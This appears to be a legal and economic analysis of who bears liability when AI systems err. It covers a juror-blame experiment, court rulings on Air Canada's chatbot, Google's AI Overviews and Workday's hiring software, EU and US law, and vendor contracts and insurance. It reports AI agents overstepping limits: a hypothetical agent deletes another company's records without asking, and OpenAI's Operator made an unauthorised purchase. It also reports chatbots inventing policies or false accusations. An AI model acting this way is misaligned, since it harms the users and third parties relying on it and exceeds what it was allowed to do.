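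- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice crying for help, once with AI and otherwise with older software, and posted the recordings. A scammer used one of them to extract a ransom from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with kidney disease followed an AI diet that a friend had passed on, ignored its advice to see a doctor, and added fasting at the friend's suggestion. The fasting put him in hospital.
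- **Leaked manuscript.** An author's friend uploaded his unpublished novel to an AI system. The deployer trained the system on the file, other users retrieved long excerpts, and the publisher cancelled the book.
- **Data loss.** Two businesses shared a server. One owner asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and it deleted the other owner's records to free up space without asking. The victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

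The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants split the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, then had them split the fault again among the other three. In the third, the researchers explained rules for turning fault into money and asked for a final split.

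Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in 97 of the 389 records (25%). That share was close to 40% for the manuscript and lost-data cases, where the AI had plainly contributed to the harm, but 16% for the kidnapping case and 10% for the diet case.

Some participants treated the AI almost as an employee. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it acted "without checking with anyone first", and declined to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% for the same deletion but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. How much fault participants gave the system was at most weakly related to how much planning, self-control or feeling they saw in the AI they use every day.

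They responded more consistently to whether a party should and could have prevented the harm. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of parties that had both contributed unintentionally but differed in their duty or ability to prevent it. In 84% of the pairs, the party with the greater duty or ability got at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. In the data-loss case, the deployer could easily have made the agent ask before deleting files. People seem likely to blame a deployer for leaving out a safeguard that is so easy to add, which gives the deployer some reason to install it.

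### Where the AI's share went

In the manuscript case, three participants each initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second phase, one of them assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer, 45% to the user and none to the AI. How much blame went to the wrong party depends on where the AI's 15% should have gone.

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
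|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer absorbs the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all three grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take the AI's whole 15%, which would bring the deployer's share to 55%. The victim's actual share is 15 points higher than in this benchmark and the user's is 10 points higher, so 25 points leaked. This exceeds the AI's 15 points because the participant also took 10 points away from the deployer.

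The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties' relative shares stay the same. Together they had 85%, so dividing each original share by 0.85 gives its benchmark. The victim's share is 13.2 points above its benchmark and the user's is 3.8 points above, so about 17 points leaked.

Of the other two participants, one moved to exactly 10%, 55% and 35%, with no leakage on either measure. The measures differ for the other, who chose 12%, 47% and 41%, which is 8 points of leakage on the absolute measure and none on the proportional one.

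Nguyen and colleagues ignored small deviations and counted how many of the AI-blaming records showed leakage:

| Blame leaked to | Absolute measure (97 records) | Proportional measure (95 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

(The two percentages add up to 100 by coincidence. Two records drop out of the second column because they had given the AI all the fault, which leaves nothing to rescale.)

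American law generally adds an employee's share of fault to the employer's, which supports the absolute measure if an AI agent is like an employee. When a party at fault can't pay, courts and statutes that redistribute its share usually divide it among the other parties in proportion to their fault, which supports the other measure.

The proportional measure can miss leakage, though. Suppose a juror first assigns 20% of the blame to the victim, none to the deployer, 60% to the user and 20% to the AI, then changes this to 25% for the victim, none for the deployer and 75% for the user. The proportional measure records no leakage, although the victim and the user have taken on the AI's entire share. The absolute measure can err in the other direction, because it counts leakage even when the deployer did nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the kidnapping and diet cases so that the deployer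 hadn't caused the harm, but only about a quarter of the AI-blaming records come from those two cases. For a deployer whose own system caused the harm, the 73% figure is probably more relevant.

### Whether jurors adjust fault to help the victim

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would change how they divided fault to get the victim paid. A calculator on the screen showed how much the victim would receive under each split. Two-thirds of the participants learned about a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a deployer with at least 51% of the fault also liable for the user's share.

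In the groups that learned such a rule, only 10 of 258 records crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not. One participant raised the deployer's fault in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%. The participant assumed that the company had led the user to think the file would be safe, but the case description contained no such assurance. Pooling all the rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that knowing the threshold raised the share of findings on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points, though the range of uncertainty around that estimate extends almost to zero.

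Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under that rule, the deployer with 30% of the fault in the worked record would owe $75,000 instead of $30,000 if the user had no money. The rule wouldn't help in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own share is still deducted from the award. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the rule could slow down smaller companies.

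### How far the jury results carry over

The leakage figures come from 97 records from 74 people. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone after reading a paragraph, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The counts show how often leakage occurred but not how large it was on average.

A more serious problem is that every participant was first able to blame the AI and then lost that option, whereas real verdict forms don't list the AI. The experiment had no control group that never saw the option, so it can't show whether jurors would have reached the same split anyway. It shows that people who have blamed an AI often don't pass all of that blame to the deployer, but not that deployers in real trials pay less than they would if nobody thought of blaming the AI.

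Jurors in these cases also had grounds to shift blame onto the victim, because Nguyen and colleagues wrote the cases so that the victim deserved roughly 10% to 50% of the fault. They would have less reason to blame the airline's customer, who only believed the airline's own website, and only 3% of YouGov's respondents put the blame mainly on customers. If jurors did shift fault onto the customer, she would recover less whether they blamed her as the user or as the victim, because she is both. Such shifts seem more likely when an agent takes instructions from a user who could have given better ones, as in the data-loss case.

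### What this means for the deployer's costs

None of these experiments measures the reputational penalty in dollars. A point on a seven-point scale can't be converted into cancelled bookings, and people's intentions after reading a story may not last until they next search for a cheap flight. The penalty for a conversational agent's errors is probably close to the penalty for similar mistakes by staff, because people's leniency toward algorithms mostly disappeared when the algorithms learned, interacted or had a name.

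Even a small discount could change what a deployer buys. In the earlier example, a deployer with a loss share of 0.3 bought scope restriction only because each error also cost it $25 in future profit. If customers' leniency cut that loss below $20, the deployer would drop the measure.

Leakage works through the deployer's share of the loss. The three splits of fault in the worked record can represent the splits the deployer expects from juries. For simplicity, suppose the deployer pays only its own share, loses no customers, and expects the same split whatever precautions it takes.

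| Expected split | Deployer's share of fault | Buys if every victim claims | Buys if 30% of victims claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer absorbs the AI's share | 55% | Automated check and scope restriction | Automated check |
| All shares grow in proportion | 47% | Automated check | Automated check |
| Participant's actual answer | 30% | Automated check | Nothing |

The deployer stops restricting scope between the first row and the second, although that wouldn't count as leakage under the proportional measure. In the last row, where there are few claims, the deployer expects to pay $9 for an error that does $100 of harm, but the check is worth buying only if an error costs the deployer more than $12.50. A reputational penalty of more than $3.50 per error would make the check worth buying again.

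## Where courts, statutes and regulators place fault

Few disputes over AI errors have reached a ruling. The best-known rulings come from a small-claims tribunal in Canada, regional courts in Germany and a federal judge in California, and none involved a jury. They mostly put the fault on the company that supplied or offered the AI, much as YouGov's respondents did. They differ on whether a careful company would have escaped liability, and each covers only certain kinds of harm.

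### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, resembles the invented refund case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused his claim. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

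Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving people false information that costs them money when they reasonably rely on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The loss was purely financial, and American negligence law often leaves such losses to contract law.

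Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused the airline for its employees' answers. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to Air Canada. He ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

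In principle, Air Canada could have defended itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Rivers found that it had not, but he had little evidence because the airline did not tell him what kind of chatbot it used. A deployer with test results and a record of correcting errors promptly might have won, but Rivers's reasons are mostly about the contradiction between the chatbot and the policy page, so it might still have lost. If tribunals infer carelessness from the wrong answer itself, negligence works much like strict liability, and testing helps a deployer only by preventing errors.

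The airline also said that its contract terms protected it, but Rivers rejected the point for lack of proof because the airline never submitted the terms. A deployer could conclude from the ruling that it should fix its chatbot, or that it should take the cheaper step of writing better terms and bringing them to the hearing.

The financial pressure on the airline depends on how many misled passengers pursue their claims. Moffatt's claim took 15 months from the first refund application to the decision. If one in five misled passengers went that far, and each won C$812.02, the airline would pay an average of about C$162 per error, a quarter of the C$650.88 that each error cost a passenger. In the earlier example, bearing a quarter of the loss justified the automated check but not scope restriction.

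The decision does not bind courts, and Business Law Today points out that it is "not a court decision". But PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) still treated it as the ruling that established companies' exposure for their chatbots, and no reported ruling has overturned it.

### Google's false answers about outsiders

Moffatt was Air Canada's customer. In the German cases, the victims had never asked the AI anything.

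In January 2026, someone typed the name of a Munich publishing house into Google and accepted a word that Google suggested adding, the German for "scam". The search results included an AI Overview, a summary written by an AI model, which described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies, and one article it cited did not mention the publisher at all.

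LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these statements about the publisher and a related company. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and must pay 80% of the court costs. It owes no damages, because the publisher had applied only for an interim order to stop. German courts can make such an order against anyone who causes the interference, whether or not that person was at fault, so care is no defence to it. (Damages under the same part of German law normally do require fault.)

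Google relied on earlier rulings that search engines don't have to act until somebody reports an obvious violation. The court replied that an overview is Google's own statement. The model had organised the answer under its own headings, added advice on what to do, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court also noted that if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have no one to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never accused it of anything.

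Google's lawyers also argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected it as a defence, so Google could not shift the blame to users who failed to check. Someone who publishes a false statement is usually still liable even if readers could disprove it with more research, as German courts had already held for newspaper front pages. The overviews would also be much less useful if people had to check every link.

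The court left open whether Google had to check its overviews before anyone complained. The publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, but a similar text was still appearing eight days later. Google could have compared the text with the linked pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by a German law firm, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more in practice than the finding that overviews are Google's own statements. The court did not limit the duty to obvious violations.

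A duty that begins with a complaint rewards fast correction more than prevention. Suppose a false answer reaches 100 people before the first complaint and would reach another 900 afterwards. A company liable only for the later 900 has a reason to staff its complaints desk, but no legal reason to stop the first 100 from seeing the answer. Because a model words its answers differently each time, the safest way to obey an order may be to switch off overviews for the name involved, which is a scope restriction.

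The regional court in Aachen soon followed Munich. On 24 September 2026 it barred Google from repeating false answers about a doctor, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The answers came from AI Mode, the part of Google's search service that writes longer replies, and attributed another professor's criminal conviction to him. He had complained twice, and Google had refused to act. The court remarked that Google could have checked his objections with its own AI, which would have found the statements false. That check would have cost almost nothing, so skipping it is hard to excuse under Hand's test. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises other companies with chatbots to set up a working process for checking and deleting false statements.

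A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June. It rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the operator only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker prefers this approach and warns that broader liability would encourage overly restrictive moderation. Both decisions could stand because they concern different areas of law, but they describe AI summaries in ways that are hard to reconcile.

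Google told reporters that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That fits poorly with the court's finding that the false connection to other companies appeared on none of the pages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company said it would appeal. No appeal decision had been reported by early December.

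American courts may give more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and found no evidence of negligence. But the only person who saw the accusation was a journalist who soon established that it was false, so the case offers little guidance on how courts would rule if a reader believed the output.

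It is also uncertain how far the Munich court's reasoning applies beyond Google, which built both the model and the search service. The court attributed the overview to Google because Google had chosen to offer the AI and because it alone could influence the algorithms. Only the first reason applies to an airline that buys an agent from a vendor. But the airline writes the refund rules the agent is supposed to follow, so it can check an answer more easily than Google can check a claim about a stranger.

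### A vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. They rejected him every time, often within minutes (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* therefore tests whether fault can shift from the employers that deployed the software to the vendor that supplied it.

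Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination, defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's case to proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was such an agent. She read the complaint as alleging that the software went beyond mechanically applying the employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Distinguishing software from human decision-makers, she wrote, could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws" (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green).

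The claims that survived allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such claims need no proof of intentional discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm, so good intentions are not a defence. A defendant can still justify the practice, for example by showing under Title VII that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A company therefore protects itself much better by comparing outcomes between groups and dropping criteria it can't justify than by documenting how carefully its engineers worked. Losing the chance of a job is enough harm for these claims, without any injury or property damage.

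If Mobley wins, Workday pays, but the employers would not automatically be excused, since they remain bound by the same laws. Applicants who can collect from one large vendor have less reason to pursue hundreds of its customers, so an employer's share of the loss could fall, along with its incentive to check the software. But Workday can correct a screening model once for every customer, while each employer sees only its own applicants. If the vendor's fix is much cheaper than many separate checks, it makes sense to place the loss on the vendor even though deployers become less careful.

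Chang would hold vendors liable when their software takes a substantive part in hiring decisions, but not when they merely supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. A vendor could respond by removing the scores. The employer would then get a less useful product and probably bear the whole risk of its decisions.

Workday can object that it is an independent contractor, not an agent, because an agent must be subject to its principal's control and employers cannot see the rules Workday's software uses to rank people. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the principal never uses it, and that employers can switch off features, audit results, override decisions or end the contract. This reply is fairly strong, because common-law agency already covers professionals whose judgment the client has no right to direct.

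The case has not reached a verdict, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. In May 2025 Judge Lin let applicants over forty join the age-discrimination claim as a group. Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In March 2026 the company asked to appeal early, arguing in part that a 2024 Supreme Court decision had undermined the age ruling by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of the law. Chang argues that the theory of vendors as agents survives that decision because the theory depends on the statute's text and the common law. On 22 June 2026 the court rejected most of Workday's challenges to newly added claims, according to FMG Law. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must also face claims under California law.

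In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts. The agent was doing what users had asked, but Amazon had not given permission, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. If the order stands, a company that runs such an agent will need to keep it off sites that refuse it, even if users instruct otherwise.

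### Europe's product liability directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software, so ordinary care is no defence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can take into account that it keeps learning after it is sold. A manufacturer may avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though EU countries can restrict that exception.

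Individuals can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property and data for professional use are excluded, and companies cannot claim. Lost wages are covered if they result from an injury, but purely financial losses are not.

| What the AI does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Gives a wrong refund rule, so a customer loses $1,000 | No, the loss is purely financial |
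| Deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, for the lost data |
| Deletes another company's customer records | No, the victim is a company |
| Overheats a boiler and starts a fire in a flat | Yes, for the damaged property |
| Rejects job applicants because of their age | No, discrimination alone does not count |

The "yes" rows assume the product was defective and the defect caused the loss. It is less clear that the directive covers injuries caused by bad advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a fault in the software or only information.

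A deployer that uses a vendor's agent as supplied is not normally the manufacturer. It becomes one if it develops the agent itself, as Air India did, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on someone else's product. An airline that puts its own brand on a vendor's chatbot could therefore count as the manufacturer.

Modifying a product can have the same effect if the change is substantial and the original manufacturer does not control it. Where product-safety rules do not define "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must create a hazard or increase the risk. A clinic that connected a general-purpose chatbot to its prescribing system would probably meet that test, but one that only uploaded its opening hours would not. Deployers therefore have a reason to keep the system to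 tasks the vendor planned for. Adding a check on the system's answers should seldom make the deployer a manufacturer, because a check rarely increases the risk.

Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant may rebut these presumptions, and detailed logs will make that easier.

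Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. No contract term can reduce the victim's rights, though the companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sued for negligence. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of purely financial errors therefore still depend on each country's contract, consumer and negligence law. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act gives harmed people only a right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies they already have.

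### American statutes and the regulators

California's AB 316 bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it probably changes less than it seems to. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) had already called the idea of the AI as an independent cause of harm "much less persuasive" than other defences, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is still responsible for it. The bill does not make deployers strictly liable or add new kinds of compensable harm. A deployer can still argue that it took reasonable care, and its lawyers can still try to shift blame to the user or the victim.

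Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. An employer in Colorado could therefore pay for part of the harm that a screening tool causes, and the developer for the rest.

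Relative fault can give a deployer a stronger incentive than a fixed split. In a hypothetical example that applies the earlier safeguard figures to decisions of this kind, a court would assign the deployer 50% of the fault if the deployer had only the automated check, and 20% if the deployer also restricted scope.

| Measures in place | Remaining harm | Deployer pays at a fixed 50% | Deployer pays if its share falls to 20% |
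|---|---|---|---|
| Check | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Check and scope restriction | $300,000 | $150,000 | $60,000 |

The restriction saves the deployer $150,000, exactly what it costs, if the deployer's share is fixed, and $240,000 if the share falls as the deployer takes more care. That extra saving disappears if courts can't tell a careful deployer from a careless one. The developer's incentive also depends on how courts respond to the developer's precautions.

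Congress has not settled who is at fault for AI errors. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. The act was still a discussion draft at the start of that month, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Britain's consumer regulator expects firms to answer for their AI, and so does the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British auditors and says firms cannot blame the "box". Regulators can also pursue errors that private claims miss. If an agent costs each of 10,000 customers £20, hardly any will go to court, but a regulator can treat the £200,000 loss as one case. Whether the threat changes what deployers spend depends on how often regulators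 act and how large the penalties are.

### Agent, careless company or defective product

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Their main argument is that a company liable for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI's has a reason to replace the employees even when the AI is worse. Suppose an employee handles a request for 60 cents and causes 5 cents of expected harm, while an AI handles it for 50 cents and causes 30 cents. Including the harm, the employee costs 65 cents and the AI costs 80. If the company isn't liable for the AI's errors, the AI costs it only 50 cents, so it chooses the AI.

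That argument supports treating people and software alike, but it does not settle how strict the rule should be. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness, but not for every mistake the employee makes. To apply the same rule to an AI agent, a court would need a standard for the agent's conduct. It could compare the agent to a careful clerk, who would not have invented a refund with the refund policy on screen. If it compared the agent to a typical AI agent instead, it would excuse many more errors. Schneier and Sanders write that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries by human writers, which suggests that they want something close to strict liability.

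Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI lawyers, doctors and influencers might then be unprofitable. "We're OK with this outcome," they write. Some worthwhile services could close too, like the airline's overnight answers in the earlier example. The essay's estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second is too high, because it assumes that every search produces an AI summary. Schneier and Sanders note that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for damages in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

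Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence instead, partly because it takes more account of benefits that an AI company creates but doesn't capture. He proposes two changes. First, courts should let people claim for economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Second, when a model does something resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of what the company did wrong. American product liability law already has a similar rule for products that malfunction.

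Ramakrishnan is writing about the companies that build large models, and his proposed changes would help some victims of deployers' errors more than others. When an agent deletes a stranger's records to free up space, the act is close to vandalism, so the victim might benefit from both changes. When an airline's chatbot misquotes a refund rule, the error is more like a badly trained clerk's mistake. Ramakrishnan's wider duty is meant for serious wrongdoing, so the airline's customer would probably still need a contract claim or a case like Moffatt's.

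Choi also favours negligence but suggests that courts compare AI developers' conduct with customary practice, as they do for doctors, because experts do not yet agree on what reasonable care requires. If the same standard applied to deployers, an airline would meet it by doing what other airlines do. The standard is predictable, but it gives no company a reason to install a better check before the rest of the industry does. Under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, a company that follows industry practice can still be negligent if the whole industry is too lax.

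The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to a Senate bill that would have held AI providers liable when users broke securities law with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Cato argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A securities firm has a compliance department and knows how it is using the tool, while the provider would have to guard against every possible violation. Plaintiffs would sue the provider anyway, because it has more money and a higher profile.

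This is a good argument for protecting a developer whose product a professional firm misuses. It doesn't justify protecting the airline, which holds the refund rules and can correct its agent more cheaply than the developer or the customer can. Cato would probably make the airline pay, and so would Schneier and Sanders. They are more likely to disagree about a customer who tricks the agent into promising a free flight. Cato points out that employers are liable only for acts within the scope of an agent's employment, and a court might decide that such a promise falls outside it. An airline would have a better case if it had barred the agent from making offers and tested whether customers could get around the ban.

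Ramakrishnan warns, however, that liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he wants regulation before release in addition to liability. The same problem could affect deployers. An airline that tests its agent, finds that it misstates the refund policy in 3% of conversations and leaves it running has produced strong evidence against itself. If the airline never tests, a customer may struggle to prove that it knew of the problem. Courts can reduce this advantage of not testing by treating the failure to test as carelessness.

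## How contracts and insurance move the loss

When a court orders an airline to pay for its AI agent's errors, the airline may recover part of the money from its vendor under their contract and part from an insurer. Its spending on safeguards depends on how much it expects to pay after these recoveries.

### Following a $1,000,000 claim

In the earlier example, an agent made 10,000 errors a year, each doing $100 of harm. Suppose the customers sue together and a court orders the airline to pay the full $1,000,000. The vendor agreed to indemnify the airline against claims caused by its product, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at the fees the airline paid over the past year, which were $200,000. The airline collects that amount and claims the other $800,000 from its insurer. After the airline pays its $100,000 deductible, the insurer pays $500,000, the policy's limit. The airline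 also pays the remaining $200,000, which brings its total to $300,000.

The airline's loss share is 30%, but it doesn't save 30 cents on every dollar of harm it prevents. The split changes as the harm shrinks:

| Measures in place | Harm | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Airline pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Check | $600,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
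| Check and scope restriction | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| All three | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

The automated check costs $50,000 and saves the airline $200,000. Scope restriction would cost $150,000 and prevent another $300,000 of harm, but the insurer would get the whole saving, so the airline has no reason to buy it. Human review would cost $180,000 and save the airline $100,000. The airline therefore buys only the automated check. A deployer's average share of losses can be a poor guide to which safeguards it will buy, because its decision depends on who would have paid for the particular errors each safeguard prevents.

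The table assumes that the insurer treats the 10,000 errors as one loss. If each customer's $100 were a separate loss with its own $100,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing and the airline would bear $800,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance firm, suggests that policies specify in advance whether, for example, similar false answers traced to one bad dataset count as a single loss.

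### What developers and vendors promise

The vendor in the example offered more generous terms than Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on its models, provide the output "as is" and disclaim any warranty that it is "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer has to decide "where human review is appropriate". The terms cap Anthropic's liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, but an airline whose AI agent misquoted a refund rule would probably recover nothing, because Anthropic never promised a correct answer.

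The terms also exclude lost revenue and goodwill, so the deployer bears the reputational loss, which can be the larger one. In April 2025, a support chatbot at the coding-software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and many subscribers cancelled (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Under terms like Anthropic's, a deployer in Cursor's position could not recover the lost revenue from its model provider.

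Contracts can also push losses from the developer to the deployer. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, replaced in January 2026, had a similar 12-month cap and made the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". It also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to "Customer Applications", the products they built with its models. The cap did not apply to indemnities, so if passengers had sued OpenAI over the airline's agent and won, the airline could have had to cover all of the damages and OpenAI's legal fees. A law that makes developers liable may therefore leave the cost with deployers unless it also restricts such clauses.

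For personal agents, the loss moves to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users of its Dots agents "responsible for actions they take". Users must also supervise the agents and take up payment errors with their bank or payment provider. In February 2025 an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, according to Haykel, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unapproved purchases. Under the current terms, the user would have to sort out such a purchase, as far as consumer law allows.

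Developers offer more protection against intellectual property claims. Anthropic has covered business customers against copyright claims since January 2024, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud covers claims over its training data and the generated output. Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to its indemnity, but the indemnity excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's inputs or from combining the model with other companies' technology.

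Vendors further down the chain may offer less. IPsoft, for example, excludes copyright claims over AI output from its indemnity and tells customers to verify everything the AI produces. According to the website State of AI, the contract-data firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre found that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer an intellectual-property indemnity. The site misstates Anthropic's current liability cap, so its figures may be unreliable.

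Developers probably treat copyright differently because they choose the training data and can filter the output for copied text. The accuracy of a refund answer depends largely on documents the airline supplies. If a developer paid for every wrong answer, the airline would have less reason to keep its refund rules up to date.

### Microsoft's copyright promise

Microsoft announced the best-known of these indemnities in September 2023. It promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistants or their output, and to pay any judgment or settlement (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). Customers had to use the built-in "guardrails and content filters" and could not try to generate infringing material. Smith, Microsoft's president, and Nowbar, its chief legal officer, reasoned that when a company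 charges for a product, the resulting legal trouble should be "our problem rather than our customers' problem".

The promise initially excluded free, consumer and custom-built products, according to Microsoft's answers to customers' questions. In November 2023 the company extended it to businesses that build on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, provided they put the required safeguards in place.

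A promise like this can give the seller a financial reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a better filter would cost Microsoft $2 million and prevent $5 million in copyright claims against its customers. Without the promise, Microsoft gains from the filter only if buyers can tell that it works and will pay more for it. With the promise, Microsoft would have to pay those claims, so the filter saves it a net $3 million even if no customer notices. Buyers can also infer something about the filters without inspecting them, because the promise would be expensive for a company with poor filters.

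The conditions give customers a reason to be careful too. Smith and Nowbar say requiring customers to use the filters creates "incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". But broad conditions make it easier for the seller to avoid paying. An analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023) said the clause about infringing inputs might work as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card for Microsoft, since people often don't realise they lack the rights to what they type in or upload.

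It is hard to know how much the promise changed Microsoft's spending. The company had already built the filters when it made the promise, and the announcement gives no figures for investment or claims paid.

### Why companies don't simply bargain their way to the right safeguards

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would take the same worthwhile precautions regardless of whom the law made liable. Suppose an airline uses a vendor's AI system, and only the vendor can install a fix that costs $60,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm. If the vendor is liable, it installs the fix to save money. If the airline is liable, it can offer the vendor $100,000 to install the fix, which leaves both better off. The fix is installed in either case, and the law affects only who pays.

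Real contracts often fall short of this. Most deployers accept standard terms by clicking a button, because negotiating and monitoring separate guarantees for thousands of small customers is expensive. In theory, a developer's greater bargaining power should affect only the price of a guarantee, since the developer could still sell one to the airline and keep most of the gain. Large buyers can do better. In a version of its agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to indemnify it and lifted the cap on its liability for injuries or deaths caused by its negligence. Those changes partly reflect legal limits on what federal agencies can promise, so an airline might not get them however much it spent.

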